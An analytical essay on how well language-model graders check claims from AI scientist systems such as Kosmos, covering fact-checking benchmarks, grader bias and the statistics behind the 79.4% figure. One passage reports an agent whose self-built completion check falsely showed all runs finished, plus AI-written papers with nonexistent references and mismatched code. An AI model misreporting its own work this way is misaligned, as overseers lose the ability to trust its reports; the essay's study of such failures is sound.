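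Reading widely can also correct a label that rests on one paper. The SciFact dataset labels as false the claim that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophages, a type of immune cell. The label is based on an abstract describing one experiment in which the marrow cells seemed to contribute little. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because the cells do contribute in other tissues and conditions, and an expert agreed.

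| Program | Underlying model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE, the best of four older fact-checkers | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen-3-32B | 72.5% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would roughly match FIRE. The best version of DeepFact-Eval scores far higher, though its published scores imply that it accepted about one in five unsupported claims. A current model would probably do better.

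The reference labels may also favour DeepFact-Eval. They come from the expert audits described earlier, and DeepFact-Eval raised the objections in two of the three rounds. Whenever an expert accepted one of its objections, the reference label changed to match its answer. If the expert was persuaded by a well-written but wrong argument, the benchmark now counts the wrong answer as correct. Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated revisions can tune the labels to a program's style, and plan to have experts recheck the labels once revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

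The hidden known-answer claims allow a fairer comparison, because their answers don't depend on any program. SmolAgents, the program that experts audited in the first round, labelled 104 of the 143 correctly, against 87 for the PhD students working alone. However, a large share of the claims in this set are false, which helps any grader that rejects many claims.

DeepFact-Eval also did well on SciFact, matching 84.6% of the labels after the team removed the NOINFO cases. Experts then examined the 29 disagreements. In 12, the dataset's own evidence didn't justify its label. For the other 17, they compared the two sets of reasons without knowing which came from the program. They couldn't settle seven, and sided with the dataset in six of the remaining ten. Huang and colleagues extrapolate to an accuracy of 94.7%. That figure is probably too high, because nobody examined the 159 claims on which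 the program and the dataset agreed, and some of those shared labels will be wrong.

### Agents that can answer UNCERTAIN

The October 2026 study *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* gave AI agents a third option besides SUPPORT and REFUTE. It tested them on 718 one-sentence claims from five expert-maintained databases. According to the databases' records, the correct answer is SUPPORT for 403 of the claims and REFUTE for 315. The team removed many claims that a small language model could judge from memory, so most of the rest required a search.

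The team's own agent, ProClaim, extracts facts from each paper, notes whether each fact supports or refutes the claim, and saves them in a file that guides the next search. A small separate program scores whether the file contains enough evidence. ProClaim stops when the score reaches 0.8, or after four rounds.

Overall, ProClaim matched 73% of the labels. The general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex, given the same tools for finding papers, each matched 68%. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

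| Claims about | ProClaim: correct | ProClaim: UNCERTAIN | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: UNCERTAIN | No search: correct | No search: UNCERTAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between proteins | 80% | 12% | 83% | 4% | 63% | 26% |
| Signals between cells | 78% | 5% | 74% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| Gene regulation | 72% | 14% | 82% | 10% | 21% | 66% |
| Planets around other stars | 66% | 14% | 55% | 33% | 7% | 89% |
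| Long-lived nuclear states | 52% | 36% | 22% | 65% | 5% | 95% |

The agents chose UNCERTAIN most often for the nuclear claims, where relevant papers are hard to find. The "no search" columns show the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering from memory. It answered UNCERTAIN for about a quarter of the claims about signals but nearly all the claims about planets and nuclear states.

No claim has UNCERTAIN as its correct label, so every UNCERTAIN answer counts as a miss. When ProClaim gave a definite label, it was right between 77% and 91% of the time, depending on the subject. Its low score on nuclear claims comes mostly from UNCERTAIN answers. We can't tell from this test whether those answers were justified.

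The model's answers also depended on the form of the evidence. In a sample of 40 nuclear claims, it answered UNCERTAIN 45% of the time after reading the abstracts ProClaim had found, but only 15% of the time after reading the facts extracted from the papers. A human grader would probably also find it easier to decide from a page of relevant findings than from a set of abstracts.

### Judging an analysis of data

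A literature search can't confirm a new result from a dataset, and such results made up more than half of the Kosmos sample. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on brain imaging claims. Each grader received the main numbers from the analysis, including the effect size, the results of alternative analyses and the outcome in a second group of participants.

The team planted a flaw in 150 of the claims. In 42 of these, the groups being compared were scanned largely at different sites, so a difference between scanners could look like a difference between brains. GPT-5.5, judging alone, accepted 29% of the 150 flawed claims. The published breakdown implies that these included about 41 of the 42 with the site problem, even though the evidence it received showed the link between site and group. A panel of three GPT-5.5 roles accepted 79% of those 42, even though one role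 was a methodology expert with a veto.

CONFIRM uses ordinary code, rather than the language model, to decide the verdict. The model writes an analysis plan, which the system locks before computing any results. The code then runs the analysis and applies five fixed tests. The effect must survive correction for the number of analyses tried, and the plan must account for site and scanner differences. The sample must be large enough, most of the reasonable alternative analyses must agree, and the result must replicate in new participants.

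The strictest version of CONFIRM accepted none of the 150 flawed claims. The team designed those flaws to break the rules that the tests enforce, so the result doesn't show that CONFIRM would catch a flaw nobody had anticipated. But confounding by site is a familiar problem in brain imaging, and a grader that misses it can't be trusted with this kind of claim.

Labelling the genuine claims was also difficult. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash assessed a fixed set of papers for each claim, Claude Opus 4.8 arbitrated, and neuroimaging experts finalized the labels. A paper counted only if it matched the claim's population, comparison, type of scan, outcome and direction.

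| Outcome for the 317 genuine claims | Claims |
|---|---|
| Strict label: the arbitrator and at least one other model agreed, and the experts reached consensus | 47 |
| Provisional label: weaker agreement | 49 |
| No label: no direct evidence in the literature | 221 |

Only 15% of the claims therefore got a label under the strict standard. Wei and colleagues excluded the 221 claims without direct evidence from their scores, which was better than treating them as false. But this limits the scores to questions that somebody has already studied, and an AI scientist's most interesting claims will often have no direct evidence either.

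Claims supported by the literature weren't always supported by the data, either. CONFIRM's strictest version did not approve 30 of 51 claims that the literature supports, and 26 of those 30 failed to replicate in the second group. Under the Kosmos scheme, a literature grader could mark a claim like this SUPPORTED and a grader who analyses the data could fail it, even if both followed their instructions.

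None of these tests had a model write an independent analysis, which the Kosmos rubric requires of human graders. Current coding agents could attempt it. A fair test would hide the original code from them and include datasets with known errors.

### Rewriting claims before anyone grades them

A model can also check claims while the AI scientist is still writing. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) explains how Google's ScientistOne does this. The system tags each factual claim with the paper, log or other file that is meant to prove it. A claim verifier then compares the claim with that source. If the claim goes beyond the source, the verifier rewords it more cautiously instead of deleting it.

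Restating claims is a good use of a model grader, because an overstated claim, such as Kosmos's about the membrane lipids, often contains a sound one. It also spares human graders from repeatedly refuting the same kind of exaggeration. But the verifier may remove an interpretation worth testing. Meng and Pfister don't report how often it restates claims, or whether scientists prefer the new versions.

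ScientistOne requires conclusions to rest on claims with recorded evidence, which would block a conclusion with no result to support it. This rule wouldn't help in the earlier example of drug A and the swapped labels. The log would contain the wrong growth rates, the claim would match the log, and the conclusion would follow from the claim.

The separate audit that Meng and Pfister describe has the same limitation. It reruns a paper's code and compares the score with the one reported, so a wrong result can pass if the faulty code produces it again. The audit is better at catching fabrication. Across 75 papers from five systems, it found no nonexistent references in ScientistOne's papers, but up to 21% of the references in the other systems' papers pointed to publications that don't exist. Some papers also described a sophisticated algorithm when the code contained only a rule of thumb.

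### Where rubric graders match scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried to make whole papers easier to grade by having scientists decide in advance what a good one would need. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions for success. Nine AI agents then each attempted all 15. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the resulting 135 papers four times by answering detailed questions based on the conditions. No paper met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its code or its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

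To test the grader, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. They then split the scientists' comments into single judgements and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether GPT-6 Astra agreed with it.

| What the scientists judged | Judgements | Covered by the rubric | GPT-6 Astra agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 (100% of those covered) |
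| Its major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 (83%) |
| Its quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 55 | 35 (64%) |

The perfect score on goals suggests that a model can apply a scientist's standard once the scientist has stated it explicitly. It may also reflect how poor the papers were. Since no paper met all its conditions, a grader that failed everything would probably have matched many of these judgements. Papers that succeed would be a harder test.

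Quality and impact are closest to what Mitchener and colleagues meant by significance. GPT-6 Astra reproduced only 35 of the scientists' 73 judgements on them (48%), where the 73 include judgements that the rubric missed. The team hadn't designed the rubrics to measure quality or impact, so better instructions might help. For now, a model's opinion that a discovery is important shouldn't count for much. This matters more for deciding which supported claims to follow up than for the label SUPPORTED, which doesn't depend on importance.

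### Where model graders go wrong

Model graders can reject claims that experts accept. *NewsBench* tested a grader on about 300 claims from AI-written news answers, a fifth of them false. The published scores imply that the grader rejected roughly a quarter of the claims that experts had accepted. This is partly because the grader was stricter than the experts, who gave ambiguous claims the benefit of the doubt. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 disputed rejections and found that the grader was right or had spotted a meaningful ambiguity in 60% of them. The other 40% were presumably mistakes. The rate could be different for scientific claims.

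Other wrongful rejections start with a failed search. In DeepFact's tests, the older fact-checker SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues explain that such programs often answer "unsupported" when they can't find the evidence. Giving the model more to read doesn't necessarily help. On 406 protein claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 60% of the labels when it read one abstract that experts had chosen, but only 52% when it read five from an ordinary search. A model grader, like a human one, should therefore list its searches.

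A grader can also share the errors of the system it grades. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned to run a set of experiments with two settings, but its launch script included only one. It then built a completion check from the script's list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent was too lenient in checking its own work in 58 of the 64 submissions the team examined closely.

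A separate grader that compared the results with the original plan would have caught the missing runs. But if it used the same model as the AI scientist, it might miss the same subtler errors that the AI scientist missed. It might also favour its own writing, a bias that Wei and colleagues note from earlier research. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and one of the nine competitors, and its own papers got the best scores. Eleven of its 15 papers passed the integrity check, compared with six for the next best agent. GPT-6 Astra may well have written the best papers, but we can't use the scientists' judgements to check, because the papers they read came from three other models.

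Label wording probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect. Ai, Wu and colleagues gave every system with access to papers the same definitions, which call for REFUTE when a thorough search finds no support. On the 85 nuclear claims, 77 of which are true, the older fact-checker FIRE gave a wrong definite answer about 80% of the time, so it must have refuted dozens of true claims. Claude Code answered UNCERTAIN for 65% of the same claims. Even when both models read the top five abstracts from the same search engine, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose UNCERTAIN for 2% of the nuclear claims and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 32%.

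So the models seem to apply the same definition very differently. A team could measure the effect of the wording by giving one model the same claims and papers under several definitions. For example, one definition could count a search that finds nothing as REFUTED and another as UNSURE. The extra runs would cost little, and anyone who plans to publish a model's labels should do this test.

None of these tests shows whether a model uses UNSURE correctly, which is a larger gap. Huang and colleagues merged INCONCLUSIVE with CONTRADICTORY for scoring, the consensus study had no claims for which UNCERTAIN was right, and CONFIRM and *NewsBench* used only two labels. The published accuracy figures therefore measure how well models separate supported claims from the rest, but not whether they can distinguish a false claim from an open question.

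### Why use them anyway

The obvious reason to use language models as graders is cost. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, so it could have checked all 28 literature claims in the Kosmos sample for about $32. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to 21 cents per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%. Building the DeepFact benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time, including later audits, for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At the outside experts' average pay of $30 an hour, that is nearly $13 per claim.

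Language models are cheap enough as graders that a team can check every claim in a report instead of a sample. A team can estimate how reliable an AI scientist is from a sample, but a reader who wants to use a particular claim needs to know whether that claim is supported. The team can also run the grader several times and send claims with inconsistent labels to an expert.

The written reasons are just as useful, because a person can check them faster than they can grade a claim from scratch. In the DeepFact experiment, experts became much more accurate when they audited a model's objections. Experts may not need to audit every objection. Huang and colleagues replayed their records and estimated that checking a random three quarters of the disputes would have given 89.5% accuracy after three rounds, compared with 90.9% for checking them all.

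Specific reasons can also help an AI scientist repair a claim. CONFIRM did not approve a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the scans had been processed with different versions of the software and the version was related to the participants' age. Given this diagnosis, GPT-5.5 added the software version to the analysis, and the revised claim passed every test and held up in new data. Across 215 rejected claims, this kind of diagnosis led to 70 revisions that passed on the data used for the search, compared with 49 when the model was given only the fact that its claim had failed. When the team tested such revisions on new data, 17% of those made with the diagnosis held up, and 7% of those made without it.

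For a report like Kosmos's, it is probably best to have a model from a different developer grade every literature claim and to have experts audit all the claims it rejects. The experts should also audit a random sample of the claims it accepts, because a grader that accepts one in five unsupported claims will let some errors through. Claims from new data still need an independent analysis, with fixed checks for familiar problems such as site differences.

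## What a figure such as 79.4% supported measures

Most people who quote the 79.4% for Kosmos want to know how far to trust another Kosmos report, and 102 claims from three reports are a fairly weak basis for judging that.

### The counts and their margins

Mitchener and colleagues published only percentages for each type of claim, but the counts can be worked out from them. The smallest sample that can produce 57.9% is 19 claims, with 11 accepted. For 82.1% it is 28 claims, with 23 accepted, and for 85.5% it is 55, with 47 accepted. These minimums add up to 102, the total number of claims, so no other combination fits unless the paper contains a misprint.

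Samples this small leave a lot to luck. A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample. If graders accept a share p of n claims, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Type of claim | Accepted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
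| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The sample can't show whether Kosmos is better at data analysis or at reporting the literature. Its weakness at interpretation is probably real. The intervals for data analysis and interpretation overlap slightly, but comparing the two with Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02.

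All of these intervals are too narrow because they treat the 102 claims as independent. Claims from one report share a dataset and often a mistake. When Kosmos mixed up the values for some of the mice, every claim that used those values was at risk, and the graders happened to receive at least one. Sharing a grader can have the same effect, since one strict person grading most of a report would lower its scores throughout.

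Survey statisticians account for this with a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per report and ρ measures how alike claims from the same report are. If each report supplied 34 claims and ρ were a modest 0.05, the design effect would be 2.65. The 102 claims would then carry about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the overall interval would widen to 64–89%. The value of 0.05 is invented, and three reports are too few to estimate the real ρ.

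Drawing the same number of claims from more reports would make the figure much more precise. With three claims from each of 34 reports and the same ρ, the sample would be equivalent to about 93 independent claims. Graders would have to learn many more datasets, which is presumably why the team didn't do this, but even ten reports would have been a clear improvement.

### The total depends on the mix

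If half of the graded claims had been interpretations, with the rest split evenly between the other two types, the same rates would have given a total of 71%:

0.5 × 57.9% + 0.25 × 85.5% + 0.25 × 82.1% = 70.9%

Without any interpretations, 84% of the claims would have been supported. The instructions described the claims as a random sample, so the mix of claim types probably resembles that of the three reports. Other reports will have a different mix, and a scientist who asks Kosmos for a mechanism will get more interpretations than one who asks for a list of proteins.

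The total can also fall when a system improves, if the mix of claims changes. Suppose a new version of Kosmos gets 65% of its interpretations accepted instead of 57.9% and matches the old version on the other types of claim, but half the claims in its reports are interpretations. Its total would be 74%, five points lower than before. Anyone comparing two versions, or two AI scientists, should compare the rates for each type of claim.

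### Correcting for graders' mistakes

The 79.4% also reflects the graders' errors. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Applying the formula to claims requires knowing the share of correct claims that graders accept (sensitivity) and the share of wrong claims that they reject (specificity).

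True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If graders are right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong claims, the estimated share of correct claims is (0.794 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or about 87%. This is higher than 79.4% because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones, so graders wrongly reject more claims than they wrongly accept. About nine of the 21 claims that failed would be correct, while about one of the 81 accepted claims would be wrong.

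Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims rejected | Implied share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 87% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 72% |
| 100% | 53% | 61% |
| 75% | 90% | 107% |

The row with 53% assumes that all of the PhD students' errors on the hidden claims described earlier came from accepting false claims, which is one possible reading of their results. Graders who made such errors at that rate would have made Kosmos look much better than it is.

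The last row is impossible because graders who accept 75% of correct claims and 10% of wrong ones would accept, on average, at most 75% of any set of claims. A result above 100% means that the assumed accuracy is wrong or that chance raised the share accepted in this sample. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the label is unrelated to whether a claim is correct. Near that total, the formula is unstable because its denominator is close to zero, so a tiny change in the observed share causes a large change in the result.

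Even when the formula works, it makes the estimate less precise. If graders are 90% accurate on both kinds of claim, the interval of 71–86% widens to 76–95%, and even this assumes that the 90% is known exactly. The correction also assumes that every claim has one right label and that graders err equally often on every type of claim. The second assumption is doubtful, since the two physicists who graded HERA's claims agreed much less about inferences than about decisions on what to measure.

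Nobody measured the Kosmos graders' accuracy, so we don't know whether correcting for their errors would raise or lower the 79.4% figure. Hiding a few dozen claims with known answers in the sample would have given a rough estimate of that accuracy. The team also reworded some claims after a grader answered UNSURE, which adds uncertainty that no formula for grader error covers.

### Which reports, and which graders

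Mitchener and colleagues call the three reports "representative" but don't name them or explain how they chose them. One was almost certainly the mouse-brain report, because the published grading instructions are for that run. The asporin claim may have come from a run on scarring of the heart muscle.

The runs described in the paper had more help than a new user's first attempt would. For a run on solar cells, the data description included a warning that Kosmos had "previously miscalculated" one measure of performance, and an instruction to prefer the values in a summary table. For a run on Alzheimer's disease, the team let Kosmos continue for 35 cycles, decided that the discoveries from cycle 8 made a more cohesive story, and wrote new titles and summaries for them before generating the final report. Early runs for three of the seven discoveries, including the mouse-brain one, differed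 in focus and results depending on how the team prepared the data.

These practices are legitimate, and careful scientists will probably use Kosmos in the same way. But if the three graded reports came from runs like these, 79.4% measures how Kosmos performs under experienced supervision. Someone who uploads a messy spreadsheet and takes the first report should expect a smaller share of its claims to be supported.

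The paper does not state whether the "independent scientists" who graded the claims were the ten co-authors credited with evaluating Kosmos's output. Four of the ten also supplied datasets and designed case studies for the paper, and five others are listed only as evaluators. A scientist who collected a dataset is well placed to spot a mistake in its analysis, but may already know which result to expect and, as a co-author, has some interest in a good score.

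Edison ran the evaluation itself. According to Rodriques and Hinks, Jon Laurent coordinated the human grading, and Benjamin Chang led the design of the report writing and the evaluations. Having an outside group choose the reports and draw the claims would have taken little effort and removed most of the doubt.

The instructions also told the graders that they were judging an AI scientist, and the graders had no human-written claims for comparison. This makes the 57.9% for interpretations especially hard to judge, because scientists overstate their conclusions too, and strict graders might reject a third of the interpretations in an ordinary journal article. The earlier study of PaperQA2 included Wikipedia statements for comparison.

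### Five unsupported claims in a narrative of 25

At the published rate, an average discovery narrative of 25 claims contains about five that a grader would not mark as supported. With the same mix as the sample, two of these would be data analysis claims, one would be a literature claim, and two would be interpretations. If unsupported claims occurred independently, about one narrative in 300 would have none. They tend to cluster, so narratives with none and narratives with many are probably both more common than independence would predict.

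Where the five fall matters more than how many there are, as Kosmos's argument about flippases in ageing neurons shows. Kosmos found that in aged mice the flippase gene *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons of the entorhinal cortex than in resilient neurons elsewhere, and that this activity fell with age in the vulnerable neurons. Other flippases might have made up for the loss, so Kosmos checked them and found that nine more had also declined. Its proposed mechanism depends on these results.

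Kosmos also found a genetic link between *Atp10a* and neurodegenerative diseases in its literature search. If that link were wrong, the argument would lose little more than background, but the mechanism would lose most of its support if the nine other flippases had not declined. The score counts each of these errors as one claim.

A conclusion that depends on several results is therefore less reliable than any of them. Suppose it requires three data analysis results, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and an inference with a 57.9% chance of being reasonable. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 36%. That chance would be higher if the three results came from the same sound analysis. It makes sense for a reader with limited time to start from the conclusion, work out which claims it requires, and check those.

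### Reproducible, but no better than chance

Reproducing a result from the same dataset catches errors in the code or the handling of the data, but not a pattern that was in the data by chance. If each of the 166 data analysis tasks in an average run tested a single relationship that didn't exist, using the usual 5% threshold, about eight would give a significant result. A grader who analysed the same data correctly would reproduce all eight and mark them SUPPORTED.

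In their November 2025 radiation biology audit, Nusrat and Nusrat looked for this kind of failure by comparing the genes in all three Kosmos hypotheses with thousands of random genes or gene sets.

| Kosmos's hypothesis | Result in the data | Random choices that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA repair genes predict a cell's later response to radiation | Correlation of −0.40 in four cell lines | 76% | Not supported |
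| OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.4% | Supported |
| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns | Hazard ratio of 2.46 in 248 patients | 37% | Ambiguous |

OGT and CDO1 are two genes from the same hypothesis about breast cancer cells, so it held for one gene out of two.

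The prostate cancer result is the clearest example of a reproducible finding that may not mean much. Its p-value of 0.007 comes from a test against the assumption that the 12 genes have no relation to recurrence. But many genes become more active when tumour cells divide quickly, and fast-growing tumours tend to return. The average activity of almost any 12 genes can therefore be somewhat related to recurrence, so the fair comparison is with other sets of 12 genes.

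The 37% may make Kosmos's genes look worse than they are, though. A hazard ratio depends on how much a score varies between patients, and the methods section doesn't mention putting the random scores on a common scale. A random set whose average barely varies could therefore get a large ratio from noise. Kosmos's genes did much better on the audit's other measure, the ranking of patients by risk, which scale doesn't affect. "Ambiguous" is a reasonable verdict, but the genes may well carry a real signal.

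The verdict on CDO1 may be too generous. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes tested (0.4%) did as well as CDO1, so if Kosmos found CDO1 by scanning thousands of genes for strong correlations, it was almost bound to find one of about this strength. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that the audit was limited by using the same 16 cell lines as Kosmos. It therefore can't distinguish a lucky pick from a real predictor, but a test on new cell lines could.

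The audit tested three hypotheses, which is far too few to provide an alternative to the 79.4% figure. Each hypothesis was also the main idea of an analysis, while the Kosmos sample included many minor supporting statements. But the audit identifies a check that the data analysis rubric lacks. When a claim singles out particular genes, the grader could run the same analysis on random genes, which takes a few extra lines of code.

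Testing the claim on data that Kosmos never saw is better still, and the Kosmos team did this for the flippase finding. They had Edison's data analysis agent test the claim in five separate runs on each dataset. All five runs supported the claim on the original mouse data, all five on another group's mouse data, and four of five on data from people with Alzheimer's disease. The runs on the original data add little, because the same agent tends to make the same choices each time. The runs on the other datasets are much stronger evidence, although using someone else's software would have been better.

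### What the graders were not asked

The rubrics don't cover whether a claim is new or important, or whether Kosmos should have done the analysis at all. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge the last gap, writing that Kosmos tends to invent unorthodox measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret.

For one claim in the paper, Kosmos averaged the levels of ten proteins from the material surrounding cells and ordered the samples along a computed timeline of disease. It reported that the average fell 3.47 times faster after a breakpoint at 0.5754 on that timeline. The data analysis agent supported this claim in all five runs. A grader who got the same numbers would have to choose SUPPORTED, even without knowing whether the breakpoint corresponds to anything that happens in a patient.

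The academic collaborators' novelty ratings can't be combined with the 79.4% to estimate how many of Kosmos's claims are both correct and new, because each group first listed the findings it considered valuable, then rated only those for novelty and depth of reasoning.

Grading one claim at a time also can't detect what a report leaves out. If Kosmos ran two reasonable analyses that disagreed and reported only one, every sentence in the report could still be graded SUPPORTED. The score doesn't show whether a second run would reach the same discovery, either. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs may not converge, and Rodriques and Hinks write that they often run Kosmos several times on one objective to sample different lines of research. They also expect Kosmos to pursue more spurious correlations in longer runs, so a rate from one length of run may not apply to another.

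### How others have restated the figure

The wording has become less careful over time. The press took the word "conclusions" from the launch announcement. Digital Watch's *AI Scientist Kosmos links every conclusion to code and citations* reported that almost 80% of conclusions were correct and attributed this to internal tests. The abstract refers to "independent scientists", but "internal" may be a fair description, given how much of the evaluation the company ran.

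*Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents the figure as a different measurement, stating that Kosmos can do six months of research in a day "with 80% reproducibility". Only the data analysis claims involved reproducing anything, and their rate was 85.5%, so 80% understates the company's best result. The phrase also overstates what was measured, because many readers will take it to mean that repeating a run gives the same findings 80% of the time, which the 102 labels can't show.

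Edison Scientific's undated *FAQ* gives another version, with expert agreement "above 75%" for outputs such as data analysis, and adds that such outputs are hard to measure definitively. The figure is presumably how often experts agree with the system, but it could easily be mistaken for how often experts agree with each other, which the Kosmos paper doesn't report.

*How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls the graded system "Legacy Kosmos" and gives no accuracy figure for its replacement. The new version could be considerably better, since the underlying models have improved and users can now correct it during a run, but the old percentage isn't evidence of whether it is. Anyone who quotes the 79.4% figure should at least give the version of Kosmos and the counts for each type of claim.
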